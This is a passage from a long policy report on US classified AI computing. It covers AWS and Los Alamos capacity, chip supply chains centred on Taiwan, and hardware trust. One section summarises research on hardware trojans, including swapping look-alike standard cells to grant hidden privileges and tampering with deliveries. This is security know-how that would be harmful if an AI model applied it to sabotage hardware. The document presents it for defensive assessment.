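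The classified share of this capacity is unknown. The nearest public figure comes from a summer 2026 announcement by AWS and Nvidia, reported in ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*. The companies plan to install 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS infrastructure for federal and national security work, with support for agencies at IL6 and above. At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each, these would use 200 to 250 megawatts, or 15 to 19 per cent of the 1.3 gigawatts. People outside the government and AWS cannot work out the classified share from this figure, because it is unclear whether the GPUs belong to the $50 billion plan, some may serve unclassified customers, and any Trainium chips in the classified regions would be additional.

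### Contractors, CoreWeave and Army land

The main thing AWS has publicly delivered since November 2025 is wider access to an existing region. In June 2026 it opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets defence contractors and research institutions run classified work in its Secret-East region. Contractors had generally needed to build and maintain their own computer rooms for this. Now a company can connect its secure facility to AWS by a private line and pay for what it uses, with approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises classified work at private firms.

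The service has a provisional authorisation at IL6, and Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it. Amazon says a contractor can set up a new classified environment in days, compared with months if it has to buy hardware. That estimate probably doesn't include the time needed to get the approval and the private line. Amazon advertises the service for generative AI, among other uses, but its announcement did not give the number of accelerators in Secret-East. A contractor that needs thousands of them may still have to wait.

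CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to large AI laboratories, is at an earlier stage. On 30 July 2026, it and the defence contractor Leidos announced a partnership to offer AI computing inside data centres accredited as SCIFs (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave would provide the infrastructure, network, storage and software that assigns jobs to machines. Leidos would help with accreditation, run the cybersecurity and adapt the system to each agency's work. The companies did not disclose any sites, contract or number of chips, and said that deployment would depend partly on federal funding.

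Constantin (2026) says in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the obstacle is clearance, not chips. That fairly describes CoreWeave's position, since it has plenty of GPUs but needs Leidos to get them into secure buildings. In May, however, the intelligence agencies were short of chips, money and suitable buildings.

The Army is offering land in exchange for computing power. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the data centres at no upfront cost to taxpayers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private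 Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that each company is likely to invest billions of dollars under a 50-year lease. In return, the Army would receive a dedicated portion of the computing power, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Army's announcement did not give the size of that portion, and the leases were not yet final.

The Army expects Fort Bliss to start in fiscal year 2027 and Dugway two years later. Fort Bliss would begin with about 100 megawatts for computing, enough for 40,000 to 50,000 accelerators at the same assumed 2 to 2.5 kilowatts each. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it would need three gigawatts of electricity by 2029. That is more than twice the power in Amazon's entire government plan.

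The Army describes both projects as commercial, and although they are on military bases, the Army's part of each would still need accreditation before it could handle Secret data. The Army's latest request for proposals, dated 19 November 2026, covers nine bases and gives first preference to data centres that can support classified work. Any proposal for a data centre must include a power plant, although developers may also propose a power plant alone.

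### Venado at Los Alamos

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado in 2024. The machine has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which each combine a conventional processor with a GPU, and 920 chips that contain only conventional processors. It has far fewer GPUs than the 100,000 that AWS and Nvidia plan for the government, but Los Alamos doesn't have to share it with other agencies' intelligence work.

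Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described Venado as its own supercomputer when it announced its agreement with OpenAI on 30 January 2025. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, later called the machine "a government computing resource". A private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. These statements indicate that the government owns Venado and a contractor runs it.

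Under the agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft would install one of OpenAI's o-series models, which reason through a problem before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that in May 2025, OpenAI's representatives, accompanied by armed security, brought o3's weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI took a risk by giving the laboratory a copy of the weights, which are among its most valuable assets.

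The o3 weights probably arrived before Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (8 May 2025) described the machine as moving to that network, as the laboratory had always planned. On 28 August, the laboratory announced that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was running o3. Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists had used the model for a wide range of research before then.

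Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear-weapons laboratories, now use Venado. They reach the model from their desktop computers over a network with no connection to the internet. Their research includes how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Officials did not let Vox's reporter ask the model questions.

OpenAI kept a limited role. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, as well as safety advice from researchers with clearances. It did not say whether those researchers could use Venado or whether OpenAI could block a use it disliked. The laboratory controls the machine, so blocking a use would probably require its cooperation.

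Los Alamos is preparing Venado's successors, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Mission will run only classified work and will replace Crossroads, an older machine the laboratory uses for weapons simulations. Vision will be used for basic science, as Venado was before it moved to the classified network. A third system, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's own research programme. HPE (2025) describes Mission and Vision as part of a $370 million investment by the Energy Department.

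The laboratory expected the first part of Mission, called Starlight, late in 2026 and full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028. Each Rubin GPU should deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of a Venado GPU, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). NVIDIA says Mission will also have 2,300 separate conventional processors, because much of the laboratory's simulation work still runs on such processors.

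### Renting against owning

Neither AWS nor Los Alamos has published figures for comparing their costs per chip. Whether renting or owning is cheaper depends mostly on how busy the chips are. Suppose an accelerator costs its owner $100 a day, including the building and staff, whether or not anyone uses it, while a rented one costs $200 for each day of use. Owning is then cheaper if the chip is busy on more than half of all days. A weapons laboratory that runs long simulations can easily use its chips that often, but a contractor with one short project may not.

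Pay-as-you-go prices also shift the cost of idle chips to AWS, which has to recover it through higher prices or long commitments. For now, AWS is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work to its cloud. An agency that has transferred its data and rewritten its software will find it harder to leave when the credits run out.

The record in 2026 does not show that renting brings newer chips sooner, even though a cloud company can add racks a few at a time while a laboratory waits for its next supercomputer. Agencies that rented from AWS were short of Grace Blackwell chips the year after Nvidia released them. AWS plans its wider expansion with Nvidia for 2027 and 2028, when Los Alamos will also receive most of its Rubin GPUs. AWS can give a new customer space in an existing classified region within days, but new classified buildings take years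 to complete, whoever owns them.

An owner is more likely than a renter to have old chips between purchases. Vox reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos used to last five or six years and now lasts three to five. Venado's GPUs are a generation older than the Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed in May 2026, so the laboratory probably can't run them on Venado. Its weapons scientists may have to wait for Mission to use those versions.

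Owning a machine gives a government more control over its use. Los Alamos could move Venado to a classified network even though this interrupted some scientific projects. AWS customers can choose what to run on the chips they rent, but AWS decides what equipment to install in the region and when to replace it.

Even laboratories that own their chips have little control over what chip companies design. Sandia's managers worry about shortages and about chips that suit AI better than physics, according to Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026). Weapons simulations need double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors small, but AI models work well with much shorter numbers. By some measures, Nvidia's Rubin chips are slower at double precision than their predecessors. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing,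 but Sandia has begun testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. The laboratories were once among the most important customers for fast chips but now compete with much larger commercial buyers.

When the government rents chips from AWS, the company's cleared employees need access to the machines for as long as the contract lasts, because AWS manages the infrastructure that its customers' work runs on. Amazon is also spending $1 billion to place thousands of AI engineers on site with customers, though it is unclear how many will work on classified projects. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's own staff run Venado, and OpenAI's cleared researchers act as advisers. This reduces the number of outsiders with access, but the government still depends on a private company, Triad, to manage the laboratory.

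Renting and owning chips differ most if a supplier leaves. An agency that lost AWS would lose the building, the chips and the people who run them. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also have classified clouds, but they might not have enough spare accelerators in a shortage. Software written for Amazon's Trainium chips would also need changes to run on another company's chips. AWS would probably have to give long notice, since an abrupt exit would disrupt intelligence work.

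A company can withdraw a model it hosts much faster. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company complied by disabling them for all its customers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic could not remotely disable a copy behind an air gap. But in a rented region, the cloud company's staff might be able to remove the copy, so an agency would need a contract that forbids it.

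Under the Army's leases, the government would keep the land but not necessarily the computers, so if an operator failed, the Army might have a large building on its base and no right to the servers inside. The government may keep the right to inspect the sites, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). The law generally lets the military revoke such leases, but the secretary of the service can waive that right, and a company investing billions of dollars will almost certainly ask for a waiver.

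If OpenAI left Los Alamos, o3 would keep running on Venado unless the licence, whose terms are not public, required the laboratory to delete it. The model would gradually fall behind newer ones. The loss could be painful, since Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it. But the laboratory could install another company's model on the same Nvidia GPUs. If HPE or Nvidia stopped supporting the hardware, Venado would run until too many parts failed, giving the laboratory some time to find a replacement.

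The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now rents computing capacity as well as owning it. On 30 June 2026, it launched a cloud on AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear-weapons design. It was the first cloud authorised for such data across the whole organisation, according to the NNSA's *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment* (2026). The cloud will connect laboratories and factories that need to share designs, and it will run the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. It could also take some of Venado's work in an emergency if AWS had enough accelerators there and OpenAI allowed its model to be moved.

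## Where the chips are made: Taiwan, Arizona and the US Secure Enclave programme

Nearly all the accelerators that agencies rent or buy start in the same few factories in Taiwan. By some estimates, the foundry TSMC produces more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Much of its chipmaking takes place less than 100 miles from China (Michigan Public, 2025), which claims Taiwan as its territory. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could cut off the American government's supply of AI chips.

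### From Nvidia's design to a finished rack

Nvidia's current GPU, Rubin, begins as a layout file that describes the shape of every layer of the chip. Nvidia sends the file to TSMC, which uses it to make a set of masks that work like stencils. TSMC uses light to print the masks' patterns onto silicon wafers, which are then cut into separate chips called dies. The Rubin systems that began shipping in volume in the second half of 2026 use TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Expands Partnerships to Boost AI Infrastructure Production*. These figures are names for generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer. TSMC still makes 3-nanometre chips only in Taiwan.

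*엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or 576 for a rack of 72 GPUs. Samsung and SK Hynix make theirs in South Korea. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that in June Nvidia certified three suppliers for this generation of memory. The third is almost certainly Micron, since no other company outside China makes such memory on a large scale. Micron is American but has made its most advanced memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix also relies on Taiwan, because TSMC makes the base chip for its newest stacks.

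The dies and the memory then go into one package. TSMC's method, CoWoS, puts them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects it to the server's circuit board. Nvidia gets its substrates from companies in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Another Taiwanese company, King Yuan Electronics, tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

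The Taiwanese companies Foxconn and Wistron assemble the finished systems at plants in several countries. Nvidia can trace each chip from the number on its die to the customer's invoice, according to Head Topics' *NVIDIAとTSMC、Foxconnが築く20年のサプライチェーン体制*. Nvidia has also cut the time between TSMC shipping the chips and the assemblers shipping a finished system from five weeks to two. Customers get their machines sooner, but this leaves few chips in stock if supply from Taiwan is disrupted.

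### What GPUs and custom accelerators share

Custom accelerators come from mostly the same factories as GPUs, so buying both may do little to protect an agency if production there is disrupted.

| Step | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t and 8i | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Google (US), with MediaTek (Taiwan) and Broadcom (US) | Amazon's Annapurna Labs, with Marvell (US) and Alchip (Taiwan) |
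| Making the dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US company) | One or more of the same three | One or more of the same three |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn and Wistron (Taiwanese companies) | Celestica (Canadian), Foxconn and Inventec (Taiwanese) | Includes Taiwanese companies |

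The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *Google推兩款新TPU擴大搶食AI商機 台積電跟著吃補* reports that Google's whole eighth generation of TPUs depends on TSMC for the dies and packaging. That includes the TPU 8tx, the version meant for confidential work. AMD's MI350 GPU also uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The assembly lines overlap too. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, describes Taiwanese server makers filling the gap between two Nvidia generations with orders for Google's and Amazon's machines.

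The designers also compete for the same scarce parts in normal times. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (the latter by value) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced dies. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on production that year. TechSoda argues that memory has since become the tighter of the two. By December 2026 dies were short as well. AMD's chief executive asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, for more wafers after he joked to customers that he had no more to share.

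Epoch AI estimates that dies are made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged roughly eight weeks before. If every TSMC plant in Taiwan stopped on the same day, chips already packaged could keep arriving for about two months, but dies still waiting for packaging would be stuck. An agency that had ordered both GPUs and TPUs would stop receiving both at about the same time.

Buying two kinds of chip protects an agency against a design flaw in one of them or a dispute with one supplier, but the best protection against a stoppage in Taiwan is to have chips and spares already on site. Installed accelerators would keep working, and an agency that owned them would be better placed than one waiting for a cloud company to add capacity.

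### What Arizona can make

TSMC is building a second base in Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2026 it raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 chip and packaging plants in total, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump put the figure at $365 billion when construction of the fifth chip plant began on 4 December, but TSMC told Reuters that the investment total had not changed. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that the company also secured up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans from the previous administration.

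Only the first plant is making chips. It has produced TSMC's 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and the City of Phoenix says its yields, the share of dies that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, use the same process family, and Nvidia has already shown a Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. But the plant's capacity is split between AI chips and other products. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026.

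The second plant will matter more for current accelerators because it will make 3-nanometre chips. TSMC finished the building in 2025 and aims for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That is about a year earlier than TSMC first planned, Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports. Before production starts, TSMC has to install the equipment and get the line to produce working chips consistently, and each customer has to test its own designs on it. By the second half of 2027, Rubin's successors will probably be close to shipping.

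The third plant is due to make 2-nanometre and newer chips by the end of the decade. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives September 2027 as the date for moving in the plant's equipment. The fifth plant has no public production date. Hartware, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, puts about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for these chips in the United States by 2030. If that happens, a stoppage in Taiwan would still cut off more than two-thirds of the company's newest chips, and American buyers would compete for the rest.

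Packaging is further behind, with TSMC still doing all its advanced packaging in Asia. A die made in Arizona therefore has to go to Taiwan before it can be used, as Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports, so an Arizona-made Blackwell is not yet much help in a Taiwan crisis. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and hopes to offer its CoWoS packaging there before 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, aims to open its own Arizona plant in early 2028, according to 정, in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*. Suppliers at a Taipei trade fair told Domino Theory that packaging is getting harder as packages grow and need more layers of wiring, so fewer companies can do it.

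Intel is the main alternative to TSMC for advanced packaging, which it already does in New Mexico. It joins dies with a technology called EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges instead of the large interposer typical of CoWoS, TSMC's technology. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) calls EMIB the only credible second source while TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027. Google's reported order is for 2028, and the dies inside those TPUs would probably still come from TSMC. Customers also can't move a finished design from one technology to the other in an emergency. Packages designed for EMIB are not directly compatible with the version of CoWoS used for the largest chips, according to *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (Jacobs).

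For now, the most plausible way to avoid Taiwan would be to combine Blackwell dies from Arizona with Korean memory and package them on Amkor's lines in South Korea. Nvidia is paying to expand those lines, though most of the new capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028. This supply chain would also need substrates from outside Taiwan and a replacement for King Yuan's testing. It might eventually fill a few urgent government orders, but it could not supply the commercial market.

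### Priority orders

The American government can have its defence orders filled before those of other customers. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act, an agency can rate an order for an approved defence programme. The supplier then generally has to accept the order and, if necessary, delay unrated ones to deliver it on time. Most rated orders are rated "DO". The rarer "DX" rating is for programmes of the highest national importance and takes precedence over DO-rated and unrated orders. BIS, the office that handles chip exports, administers the system.

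A supplier passes the rating down to its own suppliers. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for servers with HPE, HPE would use the rating in its order to Nvidia, and Nvidia would have to fill that order before a cloud company's. The delay for other customers could be small. Nvidia ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs. At that rate, all 100,000 GPUs that AWS and Nvidia plan for government work would take about six weeks to ship.

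American law applies to TSMC's plants in Arizona but cannot compel its plants in Taiwan. South Korea signed an arrangement with the Pentagon in 2023 under which Korean companies can volunteer to give Pentagon orders priority. In a crisis, Washington would be asking foreign governments for help at the same time as everyone else. A priority rating on an order also can't create factory capacity or the suitable buildings that the intelligence agencies lacked in May 2026.

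### From the Trusted Foundry to the Secure Enclave

Priority orders help an agency get chips sooner but give it no way to tell whether anyone has altered the chips. The Pentagon tried to solve that problem with the Trusted Foundry programme. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA began paying IBM to make sensitive chips at its American plants, under security rules that covered staff, design files and finished parts. The Pentagon later accredited other companies for design, mask-making, packaging and testing, so that trusted companies could handle every stage of a chip's production.

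The programme suited the specialised chips in radars, missiles and encryption devices, which often stay in service for decades, but it did not keep up with commercial computing. IBM handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Its most advanced American process remained at about 12 nanometres, the generation used for Nvidia's V100 GPU in 2017.

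The reasons for this are mostly financial. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and has to run at nearly full capacity to pay for itself, while military chips bring in only 1 to 2 per cent of the revenue of a manufacturer such as Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave*. The think tank CSIS, in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU at more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre generation and projects more than $700 million for 3 nanometres and below. If the government ordered 10,000 specially designed chips, a $700 million design would add $70,000 to the cost of each, on top of manufacturing, whereas Nvidia can spread the same sum over millions of GPUs.

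The Secure Enclave programme tries to make military chips on a commercial production line. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Intel is to make advanced chips for military and intelligence use with 18A, its most advanced process at the time. Ideally, these chips would have their own plant, but a separate cleanroom would cost too much, so Intel appears to have chosen other ways to meet the Pentagon's security standards.

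The Pentagon was originally going to pay $2.5 billion of the planned $3.5 billion award but withdrew, leaving the Commerce Department to find the money, according to Shilov, in *Intel cleared to get $3.5 billion to make advanced chips for Pentagon*. Some officials also questioned relying so heavily on one company. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted the award, by then $3.2 billion, and other unpaid subsidies into a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. Intel still had to deliver the programme to the government, which was now both a customer and a shareholder.

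In July 2026 Intel announced that it had completed RAMP-C, a preparatory Pentagon programme that gave defence companies access to 18A design tools and produced prototype chips, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips*. Secure Enclave is meant to take such designs into volume production. Intel has not published a list of the chips or the numbers delivered, which is unsurprising for this kind of work but makes progress hard to judge.

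The health of Intel's commercial business matters a great deal here because military orders alone could not keep an 18A line busy. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* reports that Intel said in November 2026 it had signed its first outside customer for the process, which it did not name. This is encouraging, but Intel's shares had lost more than half their value since the end of September, and the company could not meet demand for its own server processors.

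Secure Enclave does not yet provide an alternative to Taiwan for AI accelerators. Nvidia took part in RAMP-C, but TSMC makes its leading GPUs, and moving one to Intel's process would mean redesigning much of the chip. The programme is more likely to help first with chips the military designs for itself. A classified AI server could one day combine an Intel-made security chip with accelerators from Taiwan. This would protect some functions, but the data would still pass through a TSMC-made chip.

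### The ban on Chinese-made chips

From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which manufactures other firms' designs, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The law doesn't require anyone to make chips in America. The Defense and Commerce secretaries can extend the list, and agencies don't have to remove equipment they already have.

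The ban will have little effect on the accelerators, since these companies make none of the leading American designs. It matters more for the hundreds of minor components in a server. SMIC might have made a power controller, for example, or YMTC the flash memory in a drive. Tracing the origin of these chips can take some work, because a server maker may buy the drive from a supplier that has changed flash makers during the year.

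Procurement regulators published an advance notice in May 2024, which suggested that contractors make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains and certify the result. The regulators then missed the law's December 2025 deadline for final regulations. Contractors can't safely wait for them, because a server design chosen in 2026 may still be on sale after the ban takes effect.

Section 5949 doesn't apply to TSMC or Taiwan. It reduces the chance that a company under Beijing's influence will supply a compromised part, but somebody could still tamper with a chip made by a trusted company. American export rules address the separate risk of buyers hiding their identity. They require manufacturers such as TSMC to check who is really placing an order, after Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million TSMC chips through front companies.

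### How someone could alter a circuit

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a circuit. It could give an attacker access to protected data, weaken encryption or make the chip fail at a chosen moment. A trojan behind an air gap could not easily send secrets to its maker, so sabotage may be the bigger worry in a classified facility. Unlike a flaw in firmware, a trojan can't be removed with a software update.

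An attacker could tamper with the hardware at several stages. Someone could corrupt the design software or hide a change in a ready-made block of circuitry bought from another company. The layout file is vulnerable when the designer sends it to the factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single factory employee with access to the files could make a small substitution without the whole factory's cooperation. Later, a packaging company could add an extra die, or an assembler could add a component to the circuit board.

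Ordinary testing is designed to find manufacturing faults. A machine feeds the chip many inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. This works well if a broken circuit often gives wrong outputs. But a trojan can stay inactive until it receives a rare signal. If that signal is one particular 64-bit number, a machine that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

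A laboratory can look for the change itself by comparing photographs of the circuit with the layout file. This destroys the chip, because technicians have to grind and etch away its layers. If an attacker altered the mask, every chip printed from it will have the same trojan and one sample may be enough. If somebody added a component to ten packages in a batch of 1,000, a laboratory that destroyed five would have only about a 5 per cent chance of picking an altered one.

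Endres Puschner and colleagues ran the best-known public test of this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four chips, from the 28-, 40-, 65- and 90-nanometre generations. One researcher secretly changed the layout files after the chips had been made, which created the same mismatch as a trojan without anyone having to manufacture one. The others photographed the chips' lowest layers with an electron microscope and used an algorithm to look for differences from the layout files. They found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of circuits.

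The algorithm also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip. Puschner was cautiously optimistic about these results, which is reasonable for simple chips, but AI accelerators are much harder to check. A Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors. At the same error rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms for people to check. Blackwell's features are also several generations smaller than those on the chip where the misses occurred.

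In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same photographs with a better algorithm and found all the original changes, including the three that the first team had missed. But they also showed that the first team's changes had been fairly easy to spot. The 28-nanometre library contained five pairs of standard cells that have opposite functions but look the same in the photographs, and an attacker who knew this could choose those pairs.

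To show the danger, the researchers altered two versions of a small open-source processor design, swapping three cells in one and two in the other, so that every program could act with the highest privileges. They did this only in design files and simulation, not in manufactured chips. Anyone who tested whether the processor refused forbidden requests would notice the alteration. A version that waited for a secret signal would need more changes. More expensive microscopy or electrical measurements might also distinguish the cells.

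Designers can prevent this attack at little cost by not using cells that look alike. A government that buys finished accelerators can't make that choice, and it can't do the comparison without the layout file, which is one of a chip company's most closely guarded secrets. It would need Nvidia's or Google's help to check their chips. The Pentagon is a small customer of both, though it should have more influence over Intel.

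### How much tampering anyone has found

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a hardware trojan in an AI accelerator, or a malicious chip added to an AI server. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied there were any. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, since a good trojan is hard to find and an intelligence agency that found one might keep it secret.

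The most famous allegation concerns ordinary servers. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The implants supposedly let attackers in through the management controller, which can rewrite a server's firmware.

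Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually strong and specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, based partly on former officials who said they had known of an investigation. But nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The attack was technically possible, but if the implants had been as widespread as Bloomberg reported, someone should have found physical evidence, so the story remains unproven and looks doubtful.

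There is much better evidence that governments interfere with equipment during delivery. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 include photographs of NSA staff opening a box of Cisco network equipment to install an implant before sending it on to the customer. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives hidden in thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, usually in the packaging but occasionally in the servers themselves. In these cases, officials targeted a particular buyer or shipment and did not need to alter a chip's circuits.

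Attackers also have easier methods than a trojan. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in management-controller firmware used by several server makers. The flaw could let anyone who can reach the controller over a network take over the server without a password. An air gap keeps out most such attackers, and the owner can install a fix. A government with a limited inspection budget will therefore usually gain more from checking firmware and guarding deliveries than from examining finished accelerators under a microscope.

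## Google's confidential TPU and the physical attacks on confidential computing

Checking firmware and guarding deliveries can keep an altered machine out of a facility, but neither stops the people who run the machine from reading what is on it. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a job's data and model weights unreadable to the operator's staff and software, even while the job is running.

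On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, its first TPU system to offer cloud customers this protection. It is meant for governments and for companies in regulated industries. The accelerators are the same chips as in the TPU 8t, so any protective circuits in them must already be present in that system. Google changed the host processor and the network around them. The company explained in ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) that designing a chip takes years, whereas it can build a new system around an existing chip much faster.

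### How the protection works, step by step

A ministry that wants to run its own model on TPUs operated by someone else can send the operator the encrypted weights and keep the decryption key until it has verified the machine's identity. Google has not published the full sequence of steps for the TPU 8tx, but systems of this kind broadly work this way.

The proof depends on a root key, a secret number that the manufacturer permanently sets inside each processor during production, usually by blowing tiny fuses. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key. The processor can sign statements with keys derived from the secret, but no software should be able to read the secret itself. Google's servers also contain a separate security chip, Titan, which holds its own factory-installed keys and resists physical tampering, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security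 architecture at Google*.

The next step is a measured start-up. When the machine powers on, a small program fixed in the chip computes a cryptographic checksum, called a measurement, of the next piece of software before running it. That piece then measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The chip records the results where later software cannot overwrite them.

The ministry's job runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the host processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. AMD calls its version SEV, and the current form is SEV-SNP. Intel's equivalent is TDX, and an older Intel feature, SGX, protects part of a single program.

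The next step is attestation, in which the ministry sends the host a random number and the processor returns a signed report containing that number, the measurements and its firmware version. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report. The ministry then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.

The accelerator has to pass a similar check, because an administrator could otherwise attach a fake device that copies everything it receives. According to AMD, the TPU 8tx system verifies each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory.

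The ministry then releases its decryption key only if every measurement is correct. In a typical design, the confidential virtual machine creates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation report. The ministry encrypts the decryption key with this public key, so no other machine can read it.

The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights inside its own protected memory. Before sending them to the accelerator, it encrypts them again with a temporary key that the two have agreed on, so someone who taps the connection sees only encrypted data.

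The accelerator has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security firm NCC Group, therefore conclude that customers have to trust whoever makes the accelerator. While a job runs, its protection comes from isolation, meaning that the chip's circuits block requests from the host or from other customers' jobs. When the job ends, the system should wipe the memory before anyone else uses it.

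### What Google and AMD have disclosed

AMD says that prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and while they move among the host and the accelerators. Inside the TPU, it promises only "hardware isolation", so anyone who read the TPU's memory directly would probably find the weights unencrypted. Reading that memory would be difficult because the high-bandwidth memory has no socket or exposed cable to tap.

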